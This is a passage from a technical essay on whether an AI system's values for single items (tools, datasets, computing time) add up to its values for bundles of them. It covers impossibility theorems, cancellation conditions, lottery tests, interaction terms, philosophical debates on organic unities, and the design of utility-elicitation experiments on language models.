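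The proof first shows that every set is exactly as good as the set containing only its best and worst objects. Geist and Endriss give a short version. Suppose the objects are numbered from 1, the best, to 6, the worst. By dominance, {2,3} is better than {3}, and adding 1 to both shows that {1,2,3} is at least as good as {1,3}. Also by dominance, {1} is better than {1,2}, and adding 3 to both shows that {1,3} is at least as good as {1,2,3}. So {1,2,3} and {1,3} are equally good. The same argument works for larger sets.

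Next we compare {3} with {2,5}. If {3} is better, we can add 6 to both, and {3,6} must be at least as good as {2,5,6}. Since objects in the middle do not matter, we can fill in the missing ones, and {3,4,5,6} must be at least as good as {2,3,4,5,6}. This is impossible, because the second set is the first plus 2, which is better than all the others.

So {2,5} must be at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1,2,5} at least as good as {1,4}. If we fill in the middle again, {1,2,3,4,5} must be at least as good as {1,2,3,4}. This is also impossible, because the first set is the second plus an object worse than all the others, so either answer leads to a contradiction.

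The argument needs all six objects, because some rankings satisfy both principles when there are five or fewer. Jan Maly's *Ranking Sets of Objects* reports that even with six, the conflict disappears if we leave just one set unranked, the set of the two worst objects. An incomplete ranking also avoids the conflict. For instance, we could call A at least as good as B only if A's best object is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. This satisfies both principles for any number of objects but does not rank {2} against {1,3}.

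Barberà and Pattanaik proved that a slightly stronger form of independence, in which a strict preference must stay strict, leads to a contradiction with only three objects. Under this form, the first step of the proof above already makes {1,2,3} both better and worse than {1,3}.

Dominance is reasonable if one object will be picked from the set at random, because adding a bad object then lowers the average. The survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, also called *Ranking Sets of Objects*, reports an observation that Kannai and Peleg credit to Peter Fishburn: dominance tends to rule out rankings by total goodness, and independence tends to rule out rankings by average goodness. For example, suppose four objects have values of 10, 6, 1 and 0. The object worth 6 alone has a higher average than the objects worth 10 and 0 together (6 against 5). Adding the object worth 1 to both sets reverses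 the order (3.5 against about 3.7).

Dominance fails when the items are all welcome and are received together. The conclusion that the middle items do not matter is then absurd, because it would make all four items in the example exactly as good as {a,d}, although the four are worth 17 together and {a,d} is worth 6. Adding up positive values and the lexicographic order each produce a complete ranking of bundles for any number of items, and both satisfy even the stronger form of independence.

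Geist and Endriss later used a computer to search about a million combinations of 20 such principles and found 84 impossibility theorems. They too were mainly interested in sets of uncertain outcomes, so anyone applying one of these theorems to bundles should first check that its principles make sense for items that are received together.

Independence can also fail for bundles, though for a different reason. The system in the example prefers the notes file to the interpreter, by 4 to 3. When we add the dataset to both, it prefers the interpreter and dataset to the notes file and dataset, by 10 to 5.

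## When do the values of single items add up?

If the values of items add up, giving a system the same extra item never changes which of two bundles it prefers, because the item adds the same amount to both totals. This is the independence condition. If ≻ means "is preferred to", then for any bundles S and T and any item x outside both,

S ≻ T exactly when S ∪ {x} ≻ T ∪ {x}.

The system in the four-item example breaks this condition, so its values don't add up. But Maclagan's counts show that with five or more items, a system's ranking of bundles can satisfy independence everywhere and still not be additive.

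### Five items for which independence is not enough

The question first came up in the theory of probability. An event is a set of possible states of the world, much as a bundle is a set of items, and an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its states. Bruno de Finetti conjectured that if someone ranks all events by likelihood and the ranking satisfies independence and a few basic conditions, some assignment of probabilities must fit it. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a ranking that includes four comparisons. *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005) uses the same four, which are written below as preferences over bundles drawn from items 1 to 5.

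| Less preferred | More preferred |
|---|---|
| {1,3} | {4} |
| {1,4} | {2,3} |
| {3,4} | {1,5} |
| {2,5} | {1,3,4} |

Suppose each item has a value, written v₁ to v₅, and the values add up. Then the first three rows mean that

v₁ + v₃ < v₄,
v₁ + v₄ < v₂ + v₃,
v₃ + v₄ < v₁ + v₅.

Adding these inequalities gives 2v₁ + 2v₃ + 2v₄ < v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅. Subtracting v₁ + v₃ + v₄ from both sides gives v₁ + v₃ + v₄ < v₂ + v₅. An additive system would therefore have to prefer {2,5} to {1,3,4}, which contradicts the last row.

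We still need a complete ranking that contains these four preferences and satisfies independence. To build one, we give items 1 to 5 the values 10, 20, 50, 60 and 100, and rank all the bundles by their totals. The two bundles in each row of the table then tie, at 60, 70, 110 and 120. The only other ties come from adding the same items to both bundles in a row. We then break every tie in the direction the table shows. No item values can reproduce the resulting ranking, although it is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence, because each comparison depends only on the items the two bundles don't share.

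Conder and Slinko (2004) call a ranking like this "almost representable" in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. The five values never put a less preferred bundle ahead of a more preferred one, but they leave nine of the 496 pairs of bundles tied. A developer who used them to choose between bundles would make only small mistakes here, if any. Failures of independence can be much worse, as with {c,d} in the four-item example.

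The contradiction is easier to see if the system can have several copies of an item. Suppose it has two copies of item 1 and one each of items 3 and 4. It swaps {1,3} for {4}, then {1,4} for {2,3}, then {3,4} for {1,5}, and finally {2,5} for {1,3,4}. According to the table, every swap is an improvement, but the system ends up with exactly what it had at the start. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) uses this idea in a general test, in which probabilities fit a ranking of events exactly when extending the comparisons to multiple copies creates no such cycle. With only one copy of each item, the system can't complete the cycle, so independence doesn't rule out the preferences in the table.

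### Scott's cancellation conditions

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, which Dana Scott put in a simpler form in 1964. Van Eijck and Renne state it in full in *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014). It concerns two lists of m bundles, X₁ to X_m and Y₁ to Y_m, in which each item appears as often in one list as in the other. If every Yᵢ is at least as good as Xᵢ, then every Yᵢ must be exactly as good as Xᵢ.

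An additive system always meets this requirement because both lists have the same total value. If one list has the more valuable bundle in some row, the other list must have it in another row. In the table, each column contains items 1, 3 and 4 twice and items 2 and 5 once, yet the right-hand bundle is preferred in every row.

There is one such condition for each length of list. Lists of two bundles give independence if we compare S with T in one row and T ∪ {x} with S ∪ {x} in the other. Suppes (1974) shows in *The Measurement of Belief* that lists of three give transitivity. With A, B and C in one list and B, C and A in the other, the condition implies that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

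Scott's conditions are also sufficient. If a system completely ranks the bundles of a finite set of items and its ranking satisfies all the conditions, some set of item values reproduces the ranking. We can write each comparison as an inequality with the item values as unknowns. If no values satisfy all the inequalities, some of the inequalities, perhaps counted more than once, must add up to an impossibility such as 0 < 0. Those inequalities give two lists that break one of the conditions. Scott also required that no event be less likely than the impossible one. That makes sense for probabilities, but we can drop this requirement for items because some may be unwelcome.

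*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the conditions as an infinite list of axioms, but for a given number of items, a limited number of them is enough. Conder and Slinko count the different comparisons in each condition, counting a repeated comparison only once. Five items require checking conditions with up to four comparisons, and six items require up to five. Peter Fishburn had conjectured that n − 1 would always be enough for n items. Conder and Slinko refuted this with a ranking of the bundles of seven items that passes every condition with six or fewer comparisons but fails one with seven. They built it by breaking ties between additive totals, as in the five-item example.

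Suppes considered the conditions impractical as a theory of belief because the number of combinations to check grows quickly. In his own unpublished experiments, even ten states required an impressive number of comparisons, and he thought 30 to 50 would be unmanageable. Even if we assume independence, which lets us ignore shared items, ten items leave 29,524 different comparisons, and thirty leave about 100 trillion. A computer can quickly find out whether any additive values fit a given set of answers, but finding some shows only that those answers don't rule out additivity.

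Snow's argument for additive beliefs does not carry over to preferences over bundles. Snow imagines someone who can choose, in each row, between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if the other does. In the five-item example, this person would choose the right-hand event every time and expect to do better than with the left-hand ones. This is a mistake, because both columns pay the same amount whichever state is true. The argument works because only one state can be true, so states cannot complement each other. But a system that receives the interpreter and the dataset has both, and it can value them more together without being mistaken. Jan Maly's *Ranking Sets of Objects* accordingly describes independence as desirable for bundles when their quality is the sum of their items' utilities. Whether a particular system's values add up is an empirical question.

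### What additivity lets us infer

When the conditions hold, we can learn a lot from a few comparisons between bundles. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a person choosing an office who prefers a short commute with a large floor area to a gym with a low rent. This person also prefers a low rent alone to a gym with a large floor area.

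If we add the two comparisons, the floor area and the rent appear once on each side and cancel, so a short commute is worth at least two gyms. The person must therefore prefer the short commute to the gym, although nobody asked them to compare the two directly. But if the gym is worth much less when the rent is low, perhaps because the person could then afford a better one elsewhere, the two gyms in the sum have different values and the conclusion doesn't follow.

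### Items that come in amounts

A system can have more or less of some items, such as computing time, storage or hours of human help. For these, a version of independence is usually enough for their values to add up. A group of items is *separable* if the system ranks combinations of amounts of those items the same way whatever fixed amounts of the other items it has. For example, computing time and storage form a separable group if the system's willingness to trade one for the other doesn't depend on how much human help it gets.

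Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that we can then write the value of a bundle as

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the amount of component i. His theorem requires every group of components to be separable and at least three components to matter to the system. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, which means that a very small change in the amounts cannot cause a sudden jump in the ranking. The amounts themselves must vary without gaps.

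With only two components, separability is too weak to guarantee an additive valuation. It means little more than that the system prefers more computing time however much storage it has, and more storage however much computing time it has. Many systems that want more of both would satisfy this even if the two interacted strongly, so an additive valuation also requires a cancellation condition with three comparisons. A third component makes separability much more demanding, because the rate at which the system trades the first two against each other must stay the same as the third changes.

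W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that we don't have to check every group of components for separability. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then the components they share also form a separable group. So do the two groups combined, the components only in the first, the components only in the second, and the components in exactly one of the two. The theorem also requires that preferences are continuous, that amounts can vary without gaps, and that each component matters whatever the levels of the others. For example, if computing time and storage form a separable group, and storage and human help form another, then every group of these three components is separable and Debreu's theorem applies. For ten components in a row, it is enough to check the nine neighbouring pairs instead of all 1,022 groups.

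Having no gaps matters because it lets us balance any difference exactly. Belahcene and colleagues describe a method called even swaps, in which a person changes an option on one criterion and compensates on another until the new option is just as good as the old one. For example, a lower rent might exactly offset a longer commute. A system that can only have a notes file or not have one cannot make such fine adjustments. This is why all groups of items in the five-item example can be separable even though no values for the items add up.

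Debreu's theorem also determines the functions v₁ to vₙ, except for a common unit and a constant for each component, so we can meaningfully compare differences in value even though we started only from preferences between bundles. But with items that a system either has or lacks, many sets of values usually fit the same ranking.

Still, the values that add up may not be the ones a researcher gets from single-item questions or lotteries. Suppose a system's value for a bundle of three items, measured with lotteries, is the product of their amounts. Its ranking of bundles is additive in Debreu's sense, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. But adding the amounts themselves would often give the wrong ranking. We therefore need a way to test whether the values we have measured add up.

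### Fishburn's lottery test

Fishburn's 1965 condition is that an agent has additive values if it cares only about its chance of getting each item, and not about which items come together. To test this for the interpreter and the dataset, we offer the system two lotteries. One gives it an even chance of both items or nothing, and the other gives it an even chance of the interpreter alone or the dataset alone. Both lotteries give the system a 50 per cent chance of each item, so an additive system would be indifferent between them.

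The system in the four-item example prefers the first lottery, which is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 to it, to the second, which is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

| Items | Even chance of both or nothing | Even chance of one or the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1 |
| a and c | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| c and d | 5 | 2 | +3 |

The difference is half the interaction between the two items, so the first lottery is better if the items are complements and the second is better if they are substitutes. We can therefore tell which they are from a single preference between the lotteries, without knowing any of the values.

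We don't have to measure the zero point separately, because "nothing" is already one of the outcomes. Adding a constant to the value of every bundle, including the empty one, changes the value of both lotteries by the same amount. If we subtract 3.25 from every value, as in the centred scores, the lotteries for c and d are worth 1.75 and −1.25, so the difference is still 3.

Two items might interact only when the system has a third, so testing each pair with nothing else held is not quite enough. We also add the same third item to every outcome in both lotteries and ask again.

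The test assumes that the system maximises expected utility, meaning that it values a lottery at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. Suppose the interpreter and the dataset together were worth 4, the sum of their separate values, but the system gave the worse outcome of each lottery a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Both items or nothing would then be worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6, and one or the other would be worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. The system would prefer the second lottery even though its values were additive, and we would wrongly conclude that the items were substitutes. If a system prefers the second lottery for nearly every pair of items, it may be avoiding the risk of getting nothing.

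Another difficulty is that a system that didn't understand the question would choose each lottery about half the time, just as an additive system should. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had no clear preference, some tended to pick the same letter whichever option came first, with GPT-4o favouring "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because treating such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This supports reading a 50 per cent result as indifference, but it would be safer to check that the system chooses consistently when one lottery is made slightly better.

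### Why expected utility does not imply additivity

A system that maximises expected utility need not add up the values of items. Expected utility is a sum over outcomes that exclude one another. If a lottery gives the system either the interpreter or the dataset, it never has both, so the lottery's value depends only on the values of the two single items.

One axiom of expected utility is also called independence. It says that if a system prefers lottery L to lottery M, it should also prefer an 80 per cent chance of L to an 80 per cent chance of M when the remaining 20 per cent chance is of a third lottery, N, in both cases. In this axiom N happens instead of L or M, whereas in the independence condition for bundles the new item is added to what the system already has.

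In expected utility theory, {c,d} is just another outcome, and its value can be any number. The system in the four-item example can therefore maximise expected utility while valuing {c,d} at 10 and its items at 3 and 1.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have the expected utility property. They used the same kind of forced choice as for ordinary outcomes, but included lotteries such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of $0. They fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The average difference between the two was smaller in larger models.

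They also used events with uncertain outcomes but no stated probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average utility of individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was to win. The error was again smaller in more capable models. Its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was about −0.68.

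These results support the assumption behind Fishburn's test, which makes the test more credible for capable models. They also suggest that differences between fitted utilities carry some information about how much more a model values one item than another, because if the utilities only ranked the items, their average would not predict a lottery's utility. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, so anyone using the test on a current model should check the assumption again.

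The experiment did not test additivity. The example outcomes listed are single scenarios, such as receiving a kayak or receiving a horse. A lottery between those two would give the model one or the other, so its choices would not show whether having both is worth the sum. The system in the four-item example would pass the experiment without error. To test additivity with the same procedure, researchers could add a lottery with an even chance of nothing or both the kayak and the horse, and compare it with an even chance of one or the other. They could also ask about bundles directly.

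### The multiplicative form

A system that fails Fishburn's test may still satisfy a weaker assumption, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives. For every group of items, the system's ranking of lotteries over combinations of those items must not depend on which other items it has. Unlike an additive system, it may care about which items come together.

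If there are at least three items and the empty bundle is worth 0, the values of bundles must then follow the rule

1 + K·v(S) = the product of (1 + K·v(x)) over all items x in S,

where K is a single number for the whole valuation. For two items, this becomes

v({x,y}) = v(x) + v(y) + K·v(x)·v(y).

If K is zero, the values add up. If all the items are welcome, a positive K makes every pair complements and a negative K makes every pair substitutes. We need only one number besides the single-item values, and we could find it by measuring one pair. For twenty items, 21 numbers would give us the values of more than a million bundles.

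A multiplicative valuation passes all of Scott's conditions even when K is not zero, because we can again replace products with sums of logarithms. Suppose K is 1 and items a, b, c and d are worth 5, 4, 3 and 1. The bundle {c,d} is worth 3 + 1 + (3 × 1) = 7, so it ranks above a, but adding the values of c and d gives only 4, which would rank it below a. Adding these values therefore gives the wrong ranking, even though some other set of item values would give the right one. A researcher who checked only the ranking could correctly conclude that it was additive and still make mistakes by adding the measured values. Fishburn's test would reveal the problem, since an even chance of {c,d} or nothing is worth 3.5 and an even chance of c or d is worth 2.

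The multiplicative form uses a single number, K, to describe all interactions, so it cannot fit a set in which some items are complements and others are substitutes. The original four-item example is such a set. K would have to be 2 for the interpreter and the dataset, {c,d}, which are worth 10 together, −0.1 for the context window and the notes file, {a,b}, which are worth 7 together, and 0 for the other four pairs. Estimating K from {c,d} alone would predict a value of 49 for {a,b}, seven times the true one. Estimating it from {a,b} alone would predict 3.7 for {c,d}, which is further from 10 than the simple sum of 4.

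## What do single-item questions miss when items interact?

Estimating K takes at least one question about a pair, and questions about single items cannot replace it. To see why, take the valuation v from the four-item example and choose any number t. We can build a second valuation by changing only the bundles that contain both the interpreter (c) and the dataset (d):

v′(S) = v(S) + t if S contains both c and d,
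v′(S) = v(S) otherwise.

Both valuations assign 5, 4, 3 and 1 to the four items and 0 to the empty bundle. A system's answers depend only on these five numbers when it rates one item, chooses between two items, names a price for one item, or compares lotteries that deliver at most one item. A system with valuation v would therefore answer every such question exactly as a system with v′ would. If answers vary, both systems would give each answer with the same frequency. Even unlimited error-free answers would leave t unknown, and t can take any value. The pair {c,d} is worth 10 if t is 0, 4 if t is −6, and 1,000 if t is 990.

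Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, reach the same limit from the statistical side. They model a consumer who doesn't know her own tastes and estimates them from how much she enjoys each purchase. With two goods, her enjoyment is

u = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + ε,

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a good she has and 0 for one she lacks, α is a baseline, and ε is noise. If she only ever has one good at a time, x₁x₂ is always 0, so the interaction coefficient β₁₂ never affects anything she experiences. She has to try pairs as well as single goods. But when the model has no interaction terms, trying single goods is the best she can do, because it gives the smallest average error. The ideal experiment for values that add up is thus one that could never reveal that they don't.

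Asking only about bundles can fail too. Della Lena and colleagues also apply their model to films, treating each film as a bundle of actors and its box-office earnings as its value. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appear in exactly the same films in the data, so there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

### What we gain by ruling out complements

Single-item values become more informative if we can assume two things. The first is free disposal, so an extra item never makes a bundle worse. The second is that the valuation is *subadditive*, which *The Effectiveness of Golden Tickets and Wooden Spoons for Budget-Feasible Mechanisms* (2025) defines as V(S ∪ T) ≤ V(S) + V(T) for all bundles S and T. Then

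value of the best item in S ≤ v(S) ≤ sum of the values of the items in S.

The lower bound holds because S contains its best item, and the upper bound comes from splitting S into single items. For {a,b}, the context window and the notes file, the bounds are 5 and 9, and the true value is 7.

In a bundle of k items, the sum of the items' values is at most k times the value of the best item, so these two bounds on the bundle's value differ by at most a factor of k. If we multiply the two bounds and take the square root, the estimate is wrong by a factor of at most √k in either direction. For {a,b}, the estimate is √45, or about 6.7. The possible error is largest when all the items are equally valuable. For example, four items worth 1 each could be worth anything from 1 to 4 together, and the estimate is 2.

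The single-item values can't narrow this range. If the system can use only one item at a time, a bundle is worth as much as its best item, and if the items don't interact, it is worth the sum of their values. Both valuations are also *submodular*, meaning that an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it, so assuming this stricter property wouldn't narrow the range either. Questions about bundles would. *Sketching stochastic valuation functions* (2022) describes an algorithm that uses such questions to approximate any submodular valuation of n items to within a factor of roughly √n, compared with a factor of n when using only the best item's value.

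The bounds settle eight of the 15 comparisons between pairs in the four-item example, if we count "at least as good" as settled. Five of these rank {c,d} no higher than the other pair, because the upper bound for {c,d} is 4. All five are wrong because the interpreter and the dataset are complements.

With complements, there is no upper bound, because t can be as large as we like. We could restore one by assuming a limit on how strong complements can be. *Budget Feasible Mechanism Design via Random Sampling* (2011) considers valuations in which a bundle is never worth more than a fixed multiple of the total value of the parts we split it into. In the four-item example, the smallest such multiple is 2.5, since {c,d} is worth 10 and its items sum to 4. With that multiple, {a,b} could still be worth anything from 5 to 22.5, and we could find the multiple only by asking about bundles.

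The lower bound can also fail for tasks. A system may welcome either of two tasks alone but prefer having neither to having both, for example if it cannot finish both by the deadline.

### Writing a valuation as interaction terms

We can write any valuation as single-item values plus corrections for pairs, triples and larger sets. These corrections are the *interaction terms*, and the formula for them is called the Möbius transform. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), which uses it to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, gives it as

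m(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T) over all bundles T contained in S,

where |S| is the number of items in S. For a pair, this is the complementarity that Lehmann defined, with nothing held beforehand. For a triple, we subtract the three pairs and add back the three single items, because subtracting the pairs removes each item twice.

| Bundle | Calculation | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
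| {a,b} | 7 − 5 − 4 | −2 |
| {a,c} | 8 − 5 − 3 | 0 |
| {c,d} | 10 − 3 − 1 | +6 |
| {a,b,c} | 10 − (7 + 8 + 7) + (5 + 4 + 3) | 0 |
| {a,b,c,d} | 17 − 47 + 43 − 13 | 0 |

In the last row, 47 is the total value of the four triples, 43 that of the six pairs and 13 that of the four items. We recover a bundle's value by adding the terms of every set inside it, so all four items together are worth 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 − 2 + 6 = 17.

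Only six of the 15 terms are nonzero, so a few sentences were enough to describe the example. In general there are as many terms as bundles. *Learning to Understand* (2024) shows that finding the terms becomes manageable when only a few are nonzero and those involve small sets, and reports that many real-world functions have this structure. Whether an AI system's preferences do too has to be tested.

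A common alternative is the Shapley value, which gives each item one number by dividing every interaction term equally among the items involved. The four items then get 4, 3, 6 and 4. These numbers give the right totals for {a,b}, for {c,d} and for all four items, but they make {a,c} worth 10 instead of 8, and the context window alone 4 instead of 5. No set of four numbers could get every bundle right, because the single items fix them at 5, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to the wrong totals for {a,b} and {c,d}. *Learning to Understand* found that, in several examples, interaction terms were up to twice as faithful to the original function as Shapley values when both used the same number of terms.

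Testing every pair isn't always enough either. Suppose a system could receive write access to a program's code, a set of tests for the program, and permission to release new versions. Each is worth 2 to it and any two are worth 4, so every pair looks additive. But all three together are worth 16, because only then can the system fix a fault and publish the repair. The interaction term for the triple is 16 − 12 + 6 = 10, and only a question about all three could reveal it. The same problem can arise with bundles of any size. Even if we know the value of every bundle of up to nine items, a bundle of ten can still be worth any amount.

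### Where interactions come from

The interpreter and the dataset are complements because the system uses them jointly. *Bundling Complements* (2026) studies products sold as a core with add-ons. To model joint use, it multiplies the value of every bundle containing the core by a single premium. If the interpreter is the core, the premium has to be 7, because the dataset adds 1 without the interpreter and 7 with it. But the context window would then add 35 to a system that has the interpreter, when it adds only 5. A single premium is enough only if the core raises the value of every add-on in the same proportion.

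The paper also cites experiments in which people in several settings valued bundles in proportion to the sum of their values for the items. If the proportion is the same for every bundle of two or more items, adding item values still ranks those bundles correctly, though it can misrank them against single items. The proportion varies in the four-item example, where it is 2.5 for {c,d} and about 0.8 for {a,b}.

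Items can also duplicate one another, as the context window and the notes file do. Two such items can together be worth less than the sum of their separate values, by up to the full value of the less valuable item, depending on how much their functions overlap.

Thresholds are harder to detect. If a program needs three memory modules to run, one or two modules are worth nothing, while three might be worth 10. A system that reported no interest in one module, or in two, would be answering correctly. Thresholds also produce complicated interaction terms. If there are four modules to choose from, each of the four triples has a term of +10, and the set of all four needs a term of −30 because the fourth module adds nothing.

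Satiation means that the system has had enough. In a *budget-additive* valuation, values add up until they reach a cap. *Are Gross Substitutes a Substitute for Submodular Valuations?* (2021) gives an example with items worth 1, 1 and 2 and a cap of 2. The items could be two one-hour blocks of computing time and one two-hour block, offered to a system with two hours of work to do. The two short blocks don't interact, but either becomes worthless once the system has the long one.

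The order in which items arrive can also matter. A guide to the interpreter is more useful before a programming task than after it, but the notation {guide, task} doesn't show the order. Describing such a preference requires a value for each sequence, and four items have 24 sequences. Philosophers discuss the same problem for whole lives. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes the claim that a life that steadily improves is better than one that steadily gets worse, even if the days have the same total value. Critics reply that improvement and variety are valuable only for their effects. Variety, for example, prevents boredom. James Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, calls the claim about improving lives the "shape of a life hypothesis" and notes that most people consider it incompatible with the view that well-being at each moment fully determines the well-being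 of a life.

### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

The philosopher G. E. Moore made the general argument against adding up values in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He wrote that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". For example, he thought that a beautiful object nobody is aware of has little or no value, and that awareness alone doesn't have much either, but that the two together are very valuable. Philosophers call such wholes *organic unities*. Moore was writing about what is good in itself, not what anyone prefers, but his example has the same structure as the interpreter and the dataset.

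Heathwood describes a case in which addition gets even the direction wrong. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad, so adding them implies that someone's suffering is less bad if another person enjoys it. Most of us would think the suffering is at least as bad in that case. Heathwood attributes to Kant the response that this pleasure isn't good, because happiness is good only in someone with a good will. Moore couldn't accept this, since he held that a thing's value depends only on the thing itself, not on its surroundings.

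The two views give bundles the same value but account for it differently. On Moore's view, the dataset is always worth 1 and the pair {c,d} has an extra value of 6. On the other view, the dataset is worth 7 to a system that has the interpreter. The pair is worth 10 either way, so we can't tell which description is right by asking what the system prefers.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, applied the point to a common kind of moral argument. Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains this with James Rachels's example of two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither seems worse, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either. According to Kagan, this argument assumes that a factor makes the same contribution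 in every case.

A researcher who measured the notes file only in an AI system that already had the larger context window could easily conclude, wrongly, that the file is always worth 2. Removing one tool at a time has the same weakness, because it measures each tool only when all the others are present.

### Describing the items more finely

Some philosophers think that when the values of the parts don't seem to add up to the value of the whole, we have only listed the wrong parts. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz says he likes cycling and likes listening to music but dislikes doing both at once. He explains that he also cares about being able to focus, and once focus is counted, the values add up again.

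The same method works for the four items. Suppose the context window and the notes file both let the system recall earlier work, which is worth 2, while the window's other benefits are worth 3 and the file's are worth 2. The window is then worth 5, the file 4, and both together 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, because we count the shared benefit once. For the interpreter and the dataset, we add a feature worth 6, the ability to analyse the data, which the system has only when it has both items.

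Campbell Brown shows that the value of "X and Y" can't always be the value of X plus the value of Y unless everything is worth zero, because the sum counts any overlap twice. "X and X" would be worth twice as much as X, but "X and X" is just X. He also proves that, for propositions, additivity properly defined doesn't constrain the values of wholes. We can choose any values for the wholes and solve a set of equations for values of the parts that produce them.

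This makes addition correct again, but we can no longer use questions about single items to learn the values of bundles, because we need the values of bundles to work out the values of the parts. For example, we can't offer a system the ability to analyse the data without offering it both the interpreter and the dataset, so a question about that feature is a question about the pair. If we add a feature for every set of items, the values of the features are the interaction terms, and there can be as many of them as there are bundles. Schwarz accepts that, in the last resort, the only item on the list could be a complete description of everything that matters. Addition would then be trivially correct, since there would be only one value.

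Campbell Brown distinguishes parts that can exist alone from parts that can't. No object can be red without being some particular shade of red, so it doesn't matter much what value we give to mere redness. But half of a painting can hang on a wall by itself. If the painting is good because of the contrast between its halves, neither half has that value alone, and Brown considers additivity "quite implausible" for such things. A system can likewise have one tool or task without the others, so saying that their values add up is a claim about the system that can be false.

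A finer description is still worth looking for when a few features explain many interactions. The three blocks of computing time have two interaction terms, but we can describe both with the single fact that the system values its total hours up to two. We would then ask about amounts of computing time instead of separate blocks.

### The background a system assumes

Heathwood mentions another defence of addition, which he takes from Michael Zimmerman. On this view, merely "being pleased" has no value, good or bad, because the description leaves out what the person is pleased about. A single item can be just as incomplete: "You receive a dataset" doesn't specify whether the system will have any means of analysing it. The system may answer as if it will, since AI systems often have a code interpreter.

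The report of 1 for the dataset was correct for a system that assumed it had nothing else. If it assumed it already had the other three items, its reports would be quite different.

| Item | Value with nothing else | Value with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| a: context window | 5 | 3 |
| b: notes file | 4 | 2 |
| c: interpreter | 3 | 9 |
| d: dataset | 1 | 7 |

The ranking changes from a, b, c, d to c, d, a, b, although the system's valuation is the same. Adding up the second set of reports doesn't give correct totals either, since it makes {c,d} worth 16. The system may also assume different backgrounds for different questions. In that case the reports come from different columns, and we can't tell which column each one came from.

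Many questions in Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* presented each option as an observation about the world and required the model to choose between the states of the world those observations implied. A critic who had rerun some of the experiments argued online that such answers don't measure the value of the event alone. For example, news that someone in the United States has been saved from dying of malaria may also suggest an outbreak, because malaria is very rare there. A model that preferred to hear of a rescue in Nigeria would not necessarily value Nigerian lives more.

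Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately designed the options not to be mutually exclusive, and that the model was supposed to consider each one relative to an assumed baseline. He agreed that specifying that only one of the two events happens could imply different states of the world and so give different utilities. But he denied that this undermined the comparison of lives in different countries, because those questions were about terminal illness, which occurs everywhere. He also said that adding the words "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the size of the utilities. The critic was not convinced, and reported that the gaps between countries shrank dramatically when the question made explicit that only one event would happen.

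The two did not settle how large the effect was, but they agreed that the answers were about implied states of the world. This matters for bundles because two items can imply the same thing. Suppose a model values saving each of two people from malaria at 5, and the outbreak that either rescue implies at −3. News of one rescue is then worth 2, but news of both is worth 5 + 5 − 3 = 7, not 2 + 2 = 4, because there is only one outbreak. The two rescues would look like complements even if the model valued each life independently.

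A researcher can avoid part of the problem by giving all the reports the same starting point. For example, each prompt can state that the system has none of the other items on the list and will not receive them later.

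## Which further questions reveal the interactions?

Once all the reports start from the same background, the cheapest way to look for interactions is to ask about pairs. Written out in full, the interaction between items i and j is

v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅),

where ∅ is the empty bundle.

The last term has no effect when having nothing is worth 0, but it matters for fitted scores because their zero point is usually arbitrary. In the centred scores, the interpreter and the dataset together score 6.75, the interpreter alone scores −0.25, the dataset alone scores −2.25, and having nothing scores −3.25. The formula still gives 6, but without the last term it would give 9.25. A researcher should therefore put single items, pairs and "You receive nothing" on one list of options and fit all their scores together.

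If only pairs interact, the four single values and six pair values in the example determine the other five bundles.

| Bundle | Sum of single-item values | Pair interactions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c} | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| {a,b,d} | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| {a,c,d} | 9 | +6 | 15 |
| {b,c,d} | 8 | +6 | 14 |
| {a,b,c,d} | 13 | −2 + 6 | 17 |

For twenty items, we would need 210 values.

### Testing the prediction on triples

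To find out whether larger sets interact too, we can ask the system about some triples we didn't use in the estimates and compare its answers with the predictions. In the four-item example, we would predict 15 for {a,c,d}, and the system would also report 15. For write access, tests and release permission, which looked additive in pairs, we would predict 6, but the system would value the three together at 16.

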